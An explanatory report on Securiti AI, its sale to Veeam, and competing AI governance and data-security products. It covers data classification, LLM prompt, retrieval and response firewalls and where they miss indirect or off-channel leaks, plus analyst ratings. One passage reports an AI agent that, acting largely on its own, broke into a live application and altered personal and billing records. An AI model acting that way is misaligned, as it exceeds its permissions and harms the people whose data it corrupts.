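# Securiti AI and its competitors in AI governance software

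## What Securiti sells and how the product works

Securiti AI is a software company based in San Jose, California. Its product finds a company's sensitive data and controls which people and AI systems can reach it. Veeam, a maker of backup software, has owned Securiti since December 2025. The product belongs to two markets that now overlap, data security posture management (DSPM) and AI governance platforms. DSPM software finds and classifies a company's data, shows who or what can reach it, and flags exposure. AI governance platforms record a company's AI systems, assess their risks, apply policies to them, and keep evidence for auditors.

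Data security posture management (DSPM) addresses the problem of forgotten data in cloud storage. Because cloud storage is cheap, teams set up a repository for one project and then forget it. *GigaOm Radar for Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) v3* (Stringfellow, 2026), a review by the technology research firm GigaOm, reports that even companies with strong security tools often struggle to detect these repositories. A forgotten folder does little harm while nobody opens it, but an AI assistant that searches all of a company's files will open it the first time someone asks a relevant question. This is how the markets for DSPM and AI governance software came to overlap.

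### From privacy automation to Veeam

Rehan Jalil founded Securiti in 2018 with a team from Symantec, Blue Coat, Elastica and Cisco, VentureBeat reported. He had earlier founded Elastica, a cloud security start-up that sold for $280 million in 2015, and then run Symantec's cloud security business. According to SiliconANGLE, Securiti had 130 staff and $31 million from investors when it launched its first product, Privaci.ai. The product automated privacy paperwork, including people's requests for the data a company holds on them, consent records, checks on outside vendors and privacy impact assessments, according to Chiavetta's *Platform uses AI, bots to automate compliance practices*. Securiti moved into AI governance on 7 February 2024 with a product that combined the discovery of AI models with risk evaluation and data controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *New 'AI Governance' solution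 from Securiti aims to streamline AI model compliance* (2024). It added filters for AI applications that April. On 21 October 2025 Veeam agreed to buy Securiti in cash and stock. The deal was Veeam's largest purchase to date and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Veeam to acquire Securiti for $1.7B+ to accelerate safe AI at scale* (2025), its first in security under its current chief executive, Anand Eswaran. Veeam announced the completion of the $1.725 billion deal on 11 December 2025, took on 600 Securiti employees and made Jalil its President of Security and AI.

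### An assistant and a salary file

In a hypothetical example, a company with 3,000 employees builds an internal assistant to answer staff questions. The assistant searches the company's shared files for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant reads the files through a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. The IT department has given that account the same read access as the "All staff" group.

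A company's shared drive may contain a spreadsheet of everyone's salary that a human resources manager saved years ago in a folder open to all employees. Without an AI assistant, finding it takes luck or persistence. With the assistant running, an employee can simply ask what the head of sales earns.

### Connecting to the data and classifying it

A customer begins by giving Securiti access to its cloud accounts, office software, databases, and file servers. The product reads them through their programming interfaces, so nobody has to install anything on the machines that hold the data. Stringfellow writes that all processing takes place in the customer's own environment, while a cloud service run by Securiti produces the reports. A customer can also run the whole product on its own premises. This first step produces a list of data stores and what each contains.

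Counts of the available connections vary widely. Stringfellow cites hundreds, Veeam (2026) more than 300, and Securiti's product page *Data Security Posture Management (DSPM)* thousands. For a buyer, the systems left unconnected matter more than the total. If human resources keeps a second copy of the salary file on an old server and nobody supplies the password, no later step covers that copy.

The software next classifies the data by labeling the contents of each file or table. For example, the labels might show that a file holds pay data on 3,000 named people, and which folder it is in. The software handles audio and video as well as text, and Stringfellow describes a "Classification Tuning Agent" that adjusts the classification models without rescanning the data.

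The software can easily recognize pay data in a spreadsheet with columns headed "Name" and "Annual salary", but it is harder to recognize the same figures under the headings "N" and "B1" or in a photograph of a payslip. If the software misses the data, the file gets no label, and every control that relies on labels treats it as harmless without anyone being alerted. Mistakenly labeling a file is easier to notice. If the software labels the canteen's price list as pay data, for example, staff lose access to it and complain.

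### Building the data graph

A data graph is a stored map linking data, people, machine accounts, AI systems and the rules that apply to them. Securiti calls its version the Data Command Graph and builds it from the labels, the permissions on each data store and the list of accounts. Customers can use it to find out who or what can reach a given item, and how.

The software starts at the salary file and follows the links backwards. The file sits in a folder that the group "All staff" can read, and the assistant's service account has that group's rights, so the assistant can read the salaries. An open folder or a broad service account looks like a minor lapse on its own, but the two together expose everyone's pay. Securiti calls such a pairing a "toxic combination", and finding these is the main thing a graph adds to a plain list of files.

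The graph also holds lineage, the history of how data moved and changed. For databases, Stringfellow explains, the software works this out from query logs and from the jobs that copy data between systems. For documents, it computes a fingerprint from the content and looks for the same content elsewhere. This should find a copy of the salary file that someone in finance saved in a budget folder, but not a slide that quotes six salaries from it, because the slide's content as a whole doesn't match the spreadsheet.

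The graph also includes machine accounts. The software flags unused service accounts that can still reach sensitive data, and it can recommend withdrawing their access. Stringfellow considers this a strong feature with one gap. The product can catch exposed "secrets" (the passwords and keys that programs use to log in) while developers are building software, but Stringfellow would like it to automate more of the work of managing secrets.

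### Listing the AI systems and rating them

An AI inventory lists the models, applications and agents a company uses, including those adopted without approval, which are harder to list. Eric Andrews, then Securiti's vice president of marketing, told the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, that developers start up new models as they experiment and that their employer may not know which models they use or what data they put into them.

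Coverage depends on where a system runs. On its page *AI Security & Governance*, Securiti offers to "automatically discover" models in public clouds, but only to "collect" details of online software services and internal projects, a looser promise. The assistant in the example calls a model in the company's own cloud account, so it should appear on the list automatically. A chatbot that the marketing team pays for by credit card may not appear until someone reports it.

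Securiti then rates the risk of each entry, based on the system itself and the data the graph connects it to. It also scores every data asset and business process, and can estimate the cost of a breach from measures such as the number of exposed records and the average cost per record. In the simplest case, it multiplies the two, so 3,000 exposed salary records at an assumed $150 each give an estimate of $450,000. Executives get a chart that plots the likelihood of a breach against its impact.

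Stringfellow complains that customers must still apply some of these measures by hand. A bigger weakness is the use of an average cost per record. An average drawn from thefts of card numbers or medical files is a poor guide to the damage when colleagues learn each other's pay, which leads to grievances and resignations. The figure is useful for deciding which folder to fix first, but much less useful for forecasting losses.

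### Restricting access

This is the first step that changes anything. The customer writes a policy, such as one barring AI systems from reading pay data, and the software applies it using the labels and the graph. Depending on the policy, the software can withdraw a permission, mask certain columns, correct a setting, or move, quarantine or delete a file. It can also leave the file alone and notify the person responsible for it. Andrews gave the IAPP a similar example of a database full of sensitive financial information that no AI model should access.

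In the example, the software removes "All staff" from the folder but keeps the payroll team's access, so the assistant can no longer open the spreadsheet. It may still find the salaries, because assistants of this kind usually search an index, which is a prepared copy of the text. If the company built the index before it restricted the folder, the salaries stay in the index until someone rebuilds it.

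Automatic changes can also disrupt daily work when the classifier makes a mistake. For example, a wrong label on the day before payday could lock the payroll team out of its own files. This is a good reason to choose notification over automatic correction for some data, although the folder then stays open until a person acts.

Stringfellow lists two packages priced by the volume of data, a basic one called "Visibility & Insights" and a fuller one called "Visibility & Remediation". Judging by the names, the basic package would show a company that its salary file is open to everyone, but the company would have to restrict access itself.

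### Filtering questions, documents and answers

Runtime enforcement means checking and blocking an AI system's inputs, retrieved documents or outputs while it runs. The usual design is a checkpoint between the user and the application. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) describes such a checkpoint as a central place to enforce a company's security policies. Securiti places checks at three points and calls them large language model (LLM) firewalls. It launched them on 30 April 2024, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Securiti AI launches context-aware LLM firewalls to secure genAI applications* (2024).

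The prompt firewall can remove sensitive data from the employee's question or stop an attempt to manipulate the model. Its policies cover data, tone and topics. The retrieval firewall checks the passages that the assistant's search has found and passes on only those the policy allows. The response firewall checks the finished answer before the employee reads it. According to Securiti's *LLM Firewall Integration*, the firewalls can also warn a user or end the session.

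If the folder is still open and an employee asks what the head of sales earns, a prompt rule against questions about pay would catch that. It would probably not catch a request to draft a budget for a second head of sales on the same pay as the current one. A broader rule would start to block people who ask how to read their payslip. The internet company Cloudflare, which sells a competing filter, says in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that detection that is too broad stops legitimate questions, while lists of forbidden keywords are easy to get around.

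The retrieval check relies on the spreadsheet's label rather than the wording of the employee's question, so it is the most dependable of the three for this problem, provided that the classifier labelled the spreadsheet correctly. The response check is the most difficult, since it must recognise a bare number in a sentence as somebody's salary. Jalil has argued, in a talk with the consultancy Accenture published by the Cloud Security Alliance, that security has to extend beyond the prompt to the whole system. The salary case supports his argument, though the argument also suits Securiti, which sells the other checks.

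All three work only on traffic that passes through them, so an employee who downloads the spreadsheet and pastes it into a public chatbot at home bypasses them.

### Producing audit evidence

Audit evidence is records kept to show a regulator or auditor that a control exists and was applied. It comes from test results, logs, policy changes and statements by staff. Securiti advertises more than 800 predefined rules for checking settings, and a library of common tests in which one result can count towards several laws or standards. Veeam now says the product maps to over 100 regulatory frameworks. In February 2024, Securiti named two and mentioned "over twenty other regulations".

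The evidence for the salary file, which would be useful after a complaint, might show when the software found the open folder, who approved the change, when the permission was removed and how often the retrieval firewall has blocked the file since.

Some of the evidence, though, comes from human "attestations" that Securiti includes in its compliance assessments. A manager can confirm, for example, that the assistant went through a privacy review. The software can store that statement but can't tell whether the review was any good. A passed test shows only that a setting had the right value when the software checked it. The company in the example could give its auditor a clean report while the other copy of the salary file stayed readable on the old server.

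### What Veeam has done with the product in 2026

Veeam launched the DataAI Command Platform on 12 May 2026. Four of its six parts, for security, governance, compliance and privacy, cover ground that Securiti covered before the sale. The fifth is the data graph, which Veeam says now spans both live systems and backups. The sixth is recovery, Veeam's own business, and the company promises to undo one specific change without rolling back a whole system. StorageReview's *Veeam Expands Data Resilience Portfolio with DataAI Command Platform* (2026) listed the platform as available in May. In August, Veeam executive Tim Pfaelzer insisted, "This is not a vision: it is a product available today," as quoted by Gibson (2026) in *Veeam unveils DataAI vision in SA*. On 1 December, Veeam's website still listed "DSPM (Securiti AI)" in the menu above Tellez (2026), *What's New in Veeam Data Platform v13.2*.

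The other clear release is Intelligent ResOps for Microsoft 365, which combines the graph with backup and became generally available in October. In *The agentic AI era is forcing security and resilience into a single discipline*, Kerravala (2026) reports Eswaran's argument for it. A company in Spain had told its regulator that an AI agent, acting largely on its own, broke into a live application and altered personal data and billing records. Eswaran argued that a company can disclose a data theft, but altered data has to be restored, which requires knowing exactly which records changed. In the example, an agent that overwrote forty salaries would pose the same problem.

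Several other products were still promises, or partly so, when Veeam announced them:

- Agent Commander, which Veeam introduced on 24 February as a way to detect risky AI agents, control them and undo their mistakes, was due in "a future release" and open only for early access. Some of it has probably reached customers since, because Help Net Security's *Veeam Intelligent ResOps unifies data context and recovery* describes Intelligent ResOps as using Agent Commander to investigate and roll back agents' changes.
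- Versions of Intelligent ResOps for Veeam's own backup platform and for the login service Okta were in private preview on 15 October, according to Veeam (2026).
- Three privacy agents came in June, and Davison (2026), in *Veeam adds operational privacy, AI governance for the agentic era*, gives no release date for them. The Consent Agent tracks people's privacy choices and passes them on to every system that must honour them. The Data Subject Request Agent builds the forms through which people ask for their data, and Veeam expects it to cut the time to launch one by roughly half. The Assessment Agent drafts privacy and EU AI Act assessments from supporting evidence "with a single click".

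The last of these goes back to Securiti's origins in paperwork. It will save privacy teams a lot of typing, but how closely anyone reviews the assessment is up to the customer.

Veeam's largest ambition is to supervise AI agents in general. *How can you trust AI agents?* (Mellor, 2026) reported in July that Veeam plans to apply access rules in real time according to which agent is requesting access, and to use other AI agents for monitoring because people cannot follow thousands of them. Veeam wants to enforce control at the data rather than at the agent. "You cannot register the ones that you do not know about," Eswaran said in October, and Veeam's own survey found that more than 82% of organisations have unknown agents. Every agent must eventually access data, so a rule on the data should apply to all of them.

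The argument is sound for an agent that starts with no permissions, but weaker for one that a payroll manager sets up under the manager's login. That agent has the manager's permissions, so a rule on the salary file lets it through. To tell the agent from the manager, a company needs a separate identity for each agent, which brings back the registration problem that Veeam hoped to avoid.

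## How its rivals approach the same problem

Veeam aims to control AI agents through the data they use, and several competitors now sell similar products. These companies began with different kinds of products, and that starting point still largely determines what each one monitors well.

| Where the software starts | Products | Usual buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and assessments | Credo AI, OneTrust, IBM watsonx.governance | Compliance, privacy or legal department |
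| Data | BigID, Varonis, Cyera | Data security team, often with the privacy office |
| Cloud infrastructure or an existing suite | Wiz, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft Purview, Rubrik | Cloud security engineers, or the IT department that already runs the suite |

### Products that start from policy

A policy product usually starts with a form, in which an employee who wants to introduce an AI system describes its purpose, the model it uses and the data it will need. The product scores the risk, identifies which laws apply, assigns tasks such as a bias test to named people, and stores the results for auditors. This approach suits questions that scanning the data cannot settle, such as whether a company should let software rank job applicants at all.

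The form holds only what the person filling it in knows. In the salary example, the assistant's owner would correctly enter "shared company files" as the data source. Under "sensitive data", the owner would probably enter "none", because nobody remembers the spreadsheet. The company would then have a complete, approved record of the assistant, but the folder would still be open.

Credo AI, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells AI governance software. Its page *Measurable Trust for Every AI System* describes a registry of models, applications and agents, along with ready-made "policy packs" for the EU AI Act and several standards. The software links regulations to business context, so a model used in European healthcare gets different controls from one used in American finance. It also reads traces, the logs of each step an agent takes, and refers serious violations to a person. But the page lists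 enforcement through software release pipelines and network gateways as "planned", so the main platform mostly records and warns.

Credo AI tries to block agents' actions with a separate product, Agent Governor, which it launched in July. It works inside the harness, the software that runs an agent and decides which tools the agent can use. *Introducing Credo AI Agent Governor* (Aldana, 2026) explains that a policy can allow an action, block it, send it to a person for approval or give the agent advice. Under the middle of three settings, a coding agent can read a project's code but not the password store, and a named person must approve any new software component above a risk threshold. Aldana argues that "no action can be governed after it happens", which is a good argument for Agent Governor but also weakens the case for the trace monitoring in Credo AI's main platform.

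Agent Governor is also at an early stage, and Credo AI's website still called it a research preview in late September. According to Credo AI's *Agent Governor*, it works only with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and comes with no service guarantee for production use. Aldana says it installs rules that customers have already approved, but the product page lists writing and uploading their own policies as "coming soon", so for now they can choose only from Credo AI's. Agent Governor would do nothing about the salary file, because the assistant in the example doesn't run in Claude Code.

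Credo AI is small. Simplify's *Credo AI*, a profile on a job-listing site, lists 68 staff in March 2026 and total funding of about $40 million. More than half of that came from the $21 million round covered in Bloomberg's *Credo AI Announces $21 Million in New Capital* (2024). Credo AI also has a free competitor in the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that Microsoft (2026) released in April to check agents' actions against policy while they run. A company with good engineers can get a similar mechanism from the toolkit, which leaves Credo AI selling its knowledge of regulation.

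OneTrust, a much larger company that began in 2016 with privacy compliance, can enforce more than Credo AI's main platform. OneTrust's *Runtime Controls* describes software that finds AI systems in the three big public clouds, maps them to the data they use and turns written policies into rules that a machine can apply. A rule can block a model that requests a sensitive dataset. The software flags other problems, such as a change in the behavior of an outside supplier's model. OneTrust also supplies code that can redact or block sensitive data in prompts and answers, but a customer's developers must build it into each application. The company in the example could do that for its own assistant, which would give it a reasonable chance of catching a salary in an answer, but not for a chatbot that the marketing team rents.

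OneTrust's recent releases have added more features for monitoring AI systems than for blocking what they do. In March it announced "guardrail enforcement", which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as inspecting AI systems to check their guardrail settings and detect violations. The guardrails themselves do the blocking. IT Business Net's *OneTrust’s Fall ’26 Release Brings Continuous Governance into Enterprise Workflows* (2026) lists three new AI features for November: a library of information on outside models, a diagram of how AI systems depend on each other, and dashboards of usage and risk. All three help people decide what to restrict, and the dashboards also show personal data leaving a system.

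The Information's *OneTrust, Privacy Startup Last Valued at $4.5 Billion, Discusses Private Equity Sale* reported talks in November 2025. Captain Compliance's *OneTrust Sold in Private Equity Deal*, a blog post by another compliance vendor, announces a sale in its headline but discusses only a possible one in its text. In February 2026 OneTrust replaced its founder as chief executive with John Heyman, who had led two companies that went public and were later sold to larger ones. Heyman called OneTrust "independent" and didn't say whether it was considering going public or being sold, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Homegrown AI ‘unicorn’ with a high-tech Beltline HQ announces new CEO* (2026). Captain Compliance puts OneTrust's customers at more than 14,000 in May 2024, when the company expected to pass $500 million in annual recurring revenue that year.

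IBM's watsonx.governance comes from the older practice of model risk management in banks. It keeps a "factsheet" on each model from proposal to retirement, and tests deployed models for bias and drift (a decline in accuracy as the world changes). It suits a lender that must explain a credit model to its regulator. In the salary example, the company would learn a good deal about the language model from it but little about the folder. IBM also partners with its competitor Credo AI, which quotes an IBM product director on their joint "Compliance Accelerators", packages of regulatory requirements for customers.

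### Products that start from data

BigID, Varonis and Cyera find and classify data much as Securiti does. All three should find the salary spreadsheet and report that every employee can open it, unless the classifier makes a mistake.

BigID began in New York in 2016 as a tool for finding personal data. Privacy law requires a company to know whose data it holds as well as what kind, so the software compares the values in a file with records the company already has, such as the staff list. This helps with badly labelled data, such as the pay column headed "B1", if the numbers beside it match employee numbers in the payroll system. BigID can delete, mask or quarantine data and withdraw access to it, sometimes by passing the instruction to another vendor's tool. In August BigID (2026) announced two products for AI agents, Agentic Access Control and Intent-Based Activity Monitoring. Judging by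 the names, one limits what an agent can reach, and the other compares what it does with the task it was given. The second would be valuable against an agent that runs under a payroll manager's login, since only its behavior distinguishes it from the manager. It is also harder to build, because the software has to infer what the task required. BigID is a private company, and a $60 million funding round in March 2024 valued it at more than $1 billion.

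Varonis has worked on permissions for shared files for two decades, so the salary folder is close to an ideal case for it. Its software records who opens each file, identifies groups with access they don't use and can remove that access automatically. If only the payroll team has opened the spreadsheet in a year, the company can shut out everyone else with little risk of disruption. Proofpoint, an email security company owned by the private equity firm Thoma Bravo, agreed on 15 October to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion in cash and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (Coker, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*).

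Cyera is the youngest of the three and has raised money fastest. Its original product is DSPM software for the cloud. Since June it has also sold Agent Guardian, which lists the agents that use a company's data and finds those with more access than their work needs. Deutscher (2026), in *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push*, reports that Agent Guardian can block a single action or quarantine the whole agent. A companion product, Cyera Endpoint, runs on employees' computers and can stop them from loading business data into AI tools the company hasn't approved. It could stop an employee from pasting a spreadsheet into a public chatbot at work, but not on a home computer.

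Investors valued Cyera at $12 billion in a June funding round (Deutscher, 2026, *Cyera raises $600M at $12B valuation amid flurry of cybersecurity investments*). That is about seven times what Veeam paid for Securiti. Goldman Sachs added $400 million in September, about ten times what Credo AI has raised in total.

Products that scan data are little help when a model makes a wrong decision from sound data. For example, a recruitment model might read only the CVs it has permission to read and still mark down applicants who took a career break. A scan finds no fault because no data is exposed or mislabelled. A questionnaire at least gives a compliance officer a reason to ask for a bias test.

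### Products that start from the cloud or an existing suite

Wiz looks for ways an attacker could get into a company's cloud accounts. It reads the accounts' settings through the cloud providers' interfaces and scans copies of the disks, so customers don't have to install software on each machine. It puts the results in its own graph. A typical finding combines a server open to the internet, an unpatched flaw and a stored key that unlocks a database of customer records. Wiz has since added data classification and an inventory of AI services to the same graph. Much of its output is a ranked list of things to fix, but it can also block a dangerous setting before developers release it, and an optional sensor can interrupt an attack on a running machine. Google agreed in March 2025 to buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash and completed the purchase a year later. Wiz had about $500 million in recurring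 revenue in mid-2024, close to OneTrust's figure for the same year, and sold for seven times OneTrust's last official valuation.

Wiz is less suited to the salary example because there is no break-in, only an employee with a valid login asking an approved assistant a question. Wiz could show that the assistant's service account has very broad rights in the cloud, but it would be less likely to treat a folder shared among colleagues as urgent. It might not scan the folder at all if it is stored in office software or on an old file server.

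Palo Alto Networks, best known for network firewalls, built its competing products largely through acquisitions. It bought Dig Security for DSPM in 2023 and Protect AI, which tests and protects AI models, in 2025. Its Prisma AIRS product inspects prompts and answers as they pass between users, applications and models. It might catch a direct question about a colleague's pay, but it has the same trouble with indirect questions as Securiti's prompt firewall.

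Microsoft Purview has the advantage of already being part of the office software where most such spreadsheets are kept. It attaches a sensitivity label to a file, and an administrator can bar Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, from using files with a given label. Copilot also searches with the permissions of the employee who asks, rather than those of a shared service account. Neither feature changes who can open the folder, so if an employee can already open the salary file, Copilot can too, unless somebody has labelled it and written the rule. The assistant in the example is the company's own, so Purview's Copilot rule wouldn't cover it unless the developers connected it to Purview. For a company that uses Copilot and little else, Purview may well be enough, and the company's existing license may include much of it.

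Rubrik is the closest match to Veeam because it is also a backup company that bought a DSPM firm, acquiring Laminar in 2023. It can scan its backup copies, which are already in one system, without slowing down live servers. In August 2025 it introduced Agent Rewind, which traces what an AI agent changed and restores the earlier version. Veeam announced an equivalent six months later. Rubrik could find the salary spreadsheet and repair it after an agent overwrote forty salaries. But backup adds little for the original problem, because neither company can make information secret again once staff have read it.

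### Why the groups are converging

Each group lacked technology that another had, and buying it was quicker than building it. Security companies could detect an exposed server but not whether it held sensitive data such as payroll records, which determines how urgently anyone should act. To fill that gap, Palo Alto Networks, Rubrik and IBM all bought data security posture management (DSPM) firms in 2023 (IBM bought Polar Security). By 2025, security companies needed tools that inspect a model's inputs and outputs. That year, Check Point bought Lakera, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI.

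AI agents have since made tools for managing accounts and logins the scarce part of these products, because rules on data work poorly when the software can't tell an agent from its user. Cyera completed its $1 billion purchase of Oasis Security in September for this reason. Oasis maps the accounts that programs use, identifies which agents use them and flags excessive permissions. In June, Deutscher (2026) reported in *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* that SailPoint, which manages employees' access rights rather than data, had also bought a company that secures agents. Palo Alto Networks made the largest of these deals, agreeing in July 2025 to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, which specializes in protecting powerful accounts.

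Companies from less closely related businesses have entered the market through smaller acquisitions. Kiteworks, which sells secure file sharing, acquired a firm that applies data policies in real time across email, shared files and AI systems, according to PE Hub's *Insight Partners, Sixth Street's Kiteworks acquires AI security firm Bonfy.AI* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) describes a similar acquisition by a supplier of programming tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in October to buy Opaque Systems, which uses hardware protections to run AI on sensitive data. If model developers build such protections into their own services, customers will have less need to buy them separately.

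The money available also explains some of the pace. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) counts 37 cybersecurity deals in October, though many had nothing to do with AI governance. The Information's *How Thoma Bravo Found a Discount in a Hot Cybersecurity Market* attributes the boom to bets that AI adoption will increase demand for security products. Those bets could be wrong, and a high price for a DSPM firm is poor evidence that its product works.

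The billion-dollar deals have gone to companies that find data, secure cloud systems or control accounts. Policy products have attracted much less, apart from the talks about OneTrust, which is mostly a privacy business. One plausible reason is that a large security company can write questionnaires and map regulations itself more easily than it can build a good classifier. This makes a small policy vendor a riskier purchase, because a new owner may fold its product into a suite that the customer doesn't use. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) expects consolidation, which it says could steady start-ups' finances but also leave customers with products that no longer fit their needs.

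### How large the market is

Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, forecast in February that spending on AI governance platforms would reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030. That implies growth of about 19% a year, which is respectable but slow for a field attracting this much investment.

In late 2024, the research firm Forrester forecast that spending on off-the-shelf AI governance software would grow by 30% a year and reach nearly $16 billion in 2030. That growth rate implies about $5.5 billion for 2026, eleven times Gartner's figure.

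Gartner and Forrester can't be measuring the same thing. Gartner's category is dedicated platforms with a central AI inventory, risk and compliance management, automatic policy enforcement while AI systems run, and tools that map data use and collect evidence. Forrester's is the broader category of off-the-shelf governance software, which it expects to take about 7% of all spending on AI software. That category probably includes governance features within larger data and AI products, and any estimate for those depends on how much of a product's price the analyst assigns to governance.

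Gartner's definition also leaves out most of these vendors' business. OneTrust expected more recurring revenue in 2024 than Gartner forecast for the entire market in 2026, because its customers mainly pay for privacy and consent tools. Proofpoint's price for Varonis is nearly thirteen times that forecast. A vendor that cites the size of "the AI governance market" may therefore mean a niche worth half a billion dollars or much of the data security industry.

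## What analyst firms have rated and where Securiti stands

Analyst firms also disagree about what the AI governance market includes, which can affect a vendor's rating. In April 2026 Securiti had the highest scores in GigaOm's comparison of DSPM software. Two months later it was absent from Gartner's first comparison of AI governance platforms, although it sells much the same product in both markets.

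### How a firm makes a rating

Stringfellow's DSPM comparison for GigaOm includes only products that can discover data and identify risks to it. It excludes DSPM features that customers can get only by buying a whole platform, which probably explains why Microsoft Purview isn't among its 25 vendors.

Analyst firms also set conditions for including a vendor, and some have little to do with its software. Forrester's include market presence and "mindshare", meaning how well Forrester's corporate clients know the vendor.

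Analysts then score each vendor on a list of criteria. For a 2025 report on data governance software, Forrester spent six months assessing 13 vendors on 28 criteria, which covered the product, the vendor's strategy and customer feedback. Vendors that decline to take part may still be rated. Forrester uses public information, briefings and customer interviews for vendors that don't participate fully, according to Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave™: Data Security Platforms, Q1 2025*, a summary on a website that tracks analyst reports.

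The firm also decides how much each criterion counts, and this can change the winner. Suppose one product scores 5 for features and 3 for support, and another scores 4 and 5. If features count for 70% of the total and support for 30%, the first product wins by 4.4 to 4.3. If features and support count equally, the second wins by 4.5 to 4.0.

Finally, the firm sells the report to its clients and sells vendors the right to hand out copies, called reprints. Veeam's reprint of the GigaOm report expires on 29 April 2027. Gartner's full report on AI governance platforms is for paying clients, but IBM uses it to find customers, offering a copy to anyone who enters their contact details on its web page *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026*.

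### Securiti's scores in DSPM

GigaOm rates products from one star ("poor") to five ("exceptional") and averages the stars in three groups. Key features are eight abilities that separate good products from ordinary ones, such as data lineage. Emerging features are three that GigaOm expects to spread within 12 to 18 months. The six business criteria include ease of management and cost transparency. These are the averages that Stringfellow gave Securiti and five of its rivals on 13 April 2026:

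| Vendor | Key features | Emerging features | Business criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securiti | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Theom | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| BigID | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Varonis | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cyera | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Wiz | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

No other vendor beat Securiti in any of the three groups, but it led Theom, another DSPM specialist, by only one star in each. Across the eight key features, for example, Securiti has 38 stars and Theom has 37. Theom scores higher on the security of machine accounts, which matters a good deal for AI agents.

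Securiti, Cyera, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz all have five stars for "AI risk analysis", the criterion closest to AI governance. Wiz's average for key features is low largely because it has only two stars for scanning data on a company's own premises. Without that criterion, the average would rise from 3.8 to 4.0. The low rating matters only to companies that keep some data outside the cloud, such as a salary file on an old server.

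Veeam advertised the result as "Leader and Fast Mover", and it was Securiti's third year running as a Leader. "Fast Mover" ranks below "Outperformer", GigaOm's label for the vendors it expects to improve fastest, which Securiti (2024) had two years earlier. GigaOm also puts Securiti in the "Innovation" half of its chart, which holds young vendors and those with a recent or expected change of owner. Securiti's place there may reflect the uncertainty that followed Veeam's purchase as much as any new technology.

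The most important omission from GigaOm's scores is automated classification, on which every later control depends. GigaOm treats it as a basic ability that all 25 products have, so the tables don't show which product would recognize a photographed payslip or a pay column headed "B1".

### What customers say

Gartner also runs a review site, Peer Insights, and turns the reviews into a yearly report for each market. In the May 2024 DSPM report, Securiti was a "Customers' Choice". Its reviewers gave it an average rating of 4.7 out of 5, and 95% were willing to recommend it. To appear in the report, a vendor needed at least 20 eligible reviews in 18 months, and Gartner excluded reviews from the vendor's partners and from companies with less than $50 million in revenue. According to Cyera, a Customers' Choice must match or beat the market average for both customer experience and "user interest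 and adoption", while a vendor that does so only for customer experience is a "Strong Performer".

Securiti didn't win in 2026. *Humble Brag* (Streak, 2026), a post for the data security company Concentric AI, reports that Concentric was one of only two winners that year, and Varonis (2026) announced that it was the other. Securiti's 2025 result is less clear. Sentra, a smaller DSPM vendor, and Varonis both won, but Securiti doesn't seem to have announced an award.

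The reason is more likely a shortage of reviews than unhappy customers. By June 2026, Gartner's review page for the product, *Securiti Data Security Posture Management*, showed an average of 4.7 from 52 ratings. Concentric AI, Varonis and Cyera each had more than 300 ratings. Cyera's average was slightly lower, at 4.6.

Differences this small in average ratings mean little. Sentra advertised its 4.9 in 2025 against Cyera's 4.8, but its score came from 43 reviews. If one reviewer had given one star instead of five, Sentra's average would have fallen by about 0.1, erasing its lead.

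The written comments are more useful than the averages. One reviewer wrote that scans of OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing services, crashed at times and took weeks of updates to stabilize. Another, in March 2024, complained of "buggy updates" during the rollout. GigaOm gives Securiti five stars for ease of management, and Stringfellow begins his account of deployment by saying that the vendor "does not consider the product complex to deploy". Two complaints don't prove him wrong, and one of them is more than two years old. But many companies keep their spreadsheets in SharePoint, so a buyer should test that connection before signing.

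### Privacy software

Securiti's longest record is in privacy management, its original business. Forrester named it a Leader in an early 2020 comparison of 15 vendors and again in 2021. In the late 2023 edition, Forrester assessed 11 vendors on 34 criteria and gave Securiti the highest possible score on 16. Securiti quotes Forrester as calling it "the most innovative vendor in the privacy management market".

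The next edition came out in late 2025, around the time of the sale to Veeam. Forrester named OneTrust and BigID Leaders, with top scores on 22 and 19 criteria respectively. The vendors' announcements don't make clear whether Securiti was rated or how it placed. After the sale closed in December, Securiti was still advertising the 2023 rating on its website. A company would normally replace an old rating with a newer Leader rating, so Forrester may have left Securiti out or placed it lower. Or nobody may have updated the page during the takeover.

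### AI governance platforms

Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms on 16 June 2026. The chart rates vendors on ability to execute and completeness of vision. Leaders do well on both, Challengers mainly on execution and Visionaries mainly on vision, while Niche Players trail on both. The free summary of a companion report, Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), lists the 13 vendors, and Securiti isn't among them.

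The placements come from vendors' pages because Gartner's report is behind a paywall. According to the chart description on OneTrust's page, IBM is highest and furthest right among the Leaders, ahead of ServiceNow and Truyo. Holistic AI is the only Challenger. OneTrust, ModelOp, Airia, Credo AI and Monitaur are Visionaries, with Credo AI and Monitaur lower on execution than the other three. SAP, Relyance AI, Cranium AI and Saidot are Niche Players.

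Forrester had compared ten AI governance vendors in the third quarter of 2025 and reached some different conclusions.

| Vendor | Forrester, Q3 2025 | Gartner, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Leader | Leader |
| Credo AI | Leader | Visionary |
| Monitaur | Strong Performer | Visionary |
| OneTrust | Not rated | Visionary |
| ModelOp | Not rated | Visionary |
| Securiti | Unknown | Not rated |

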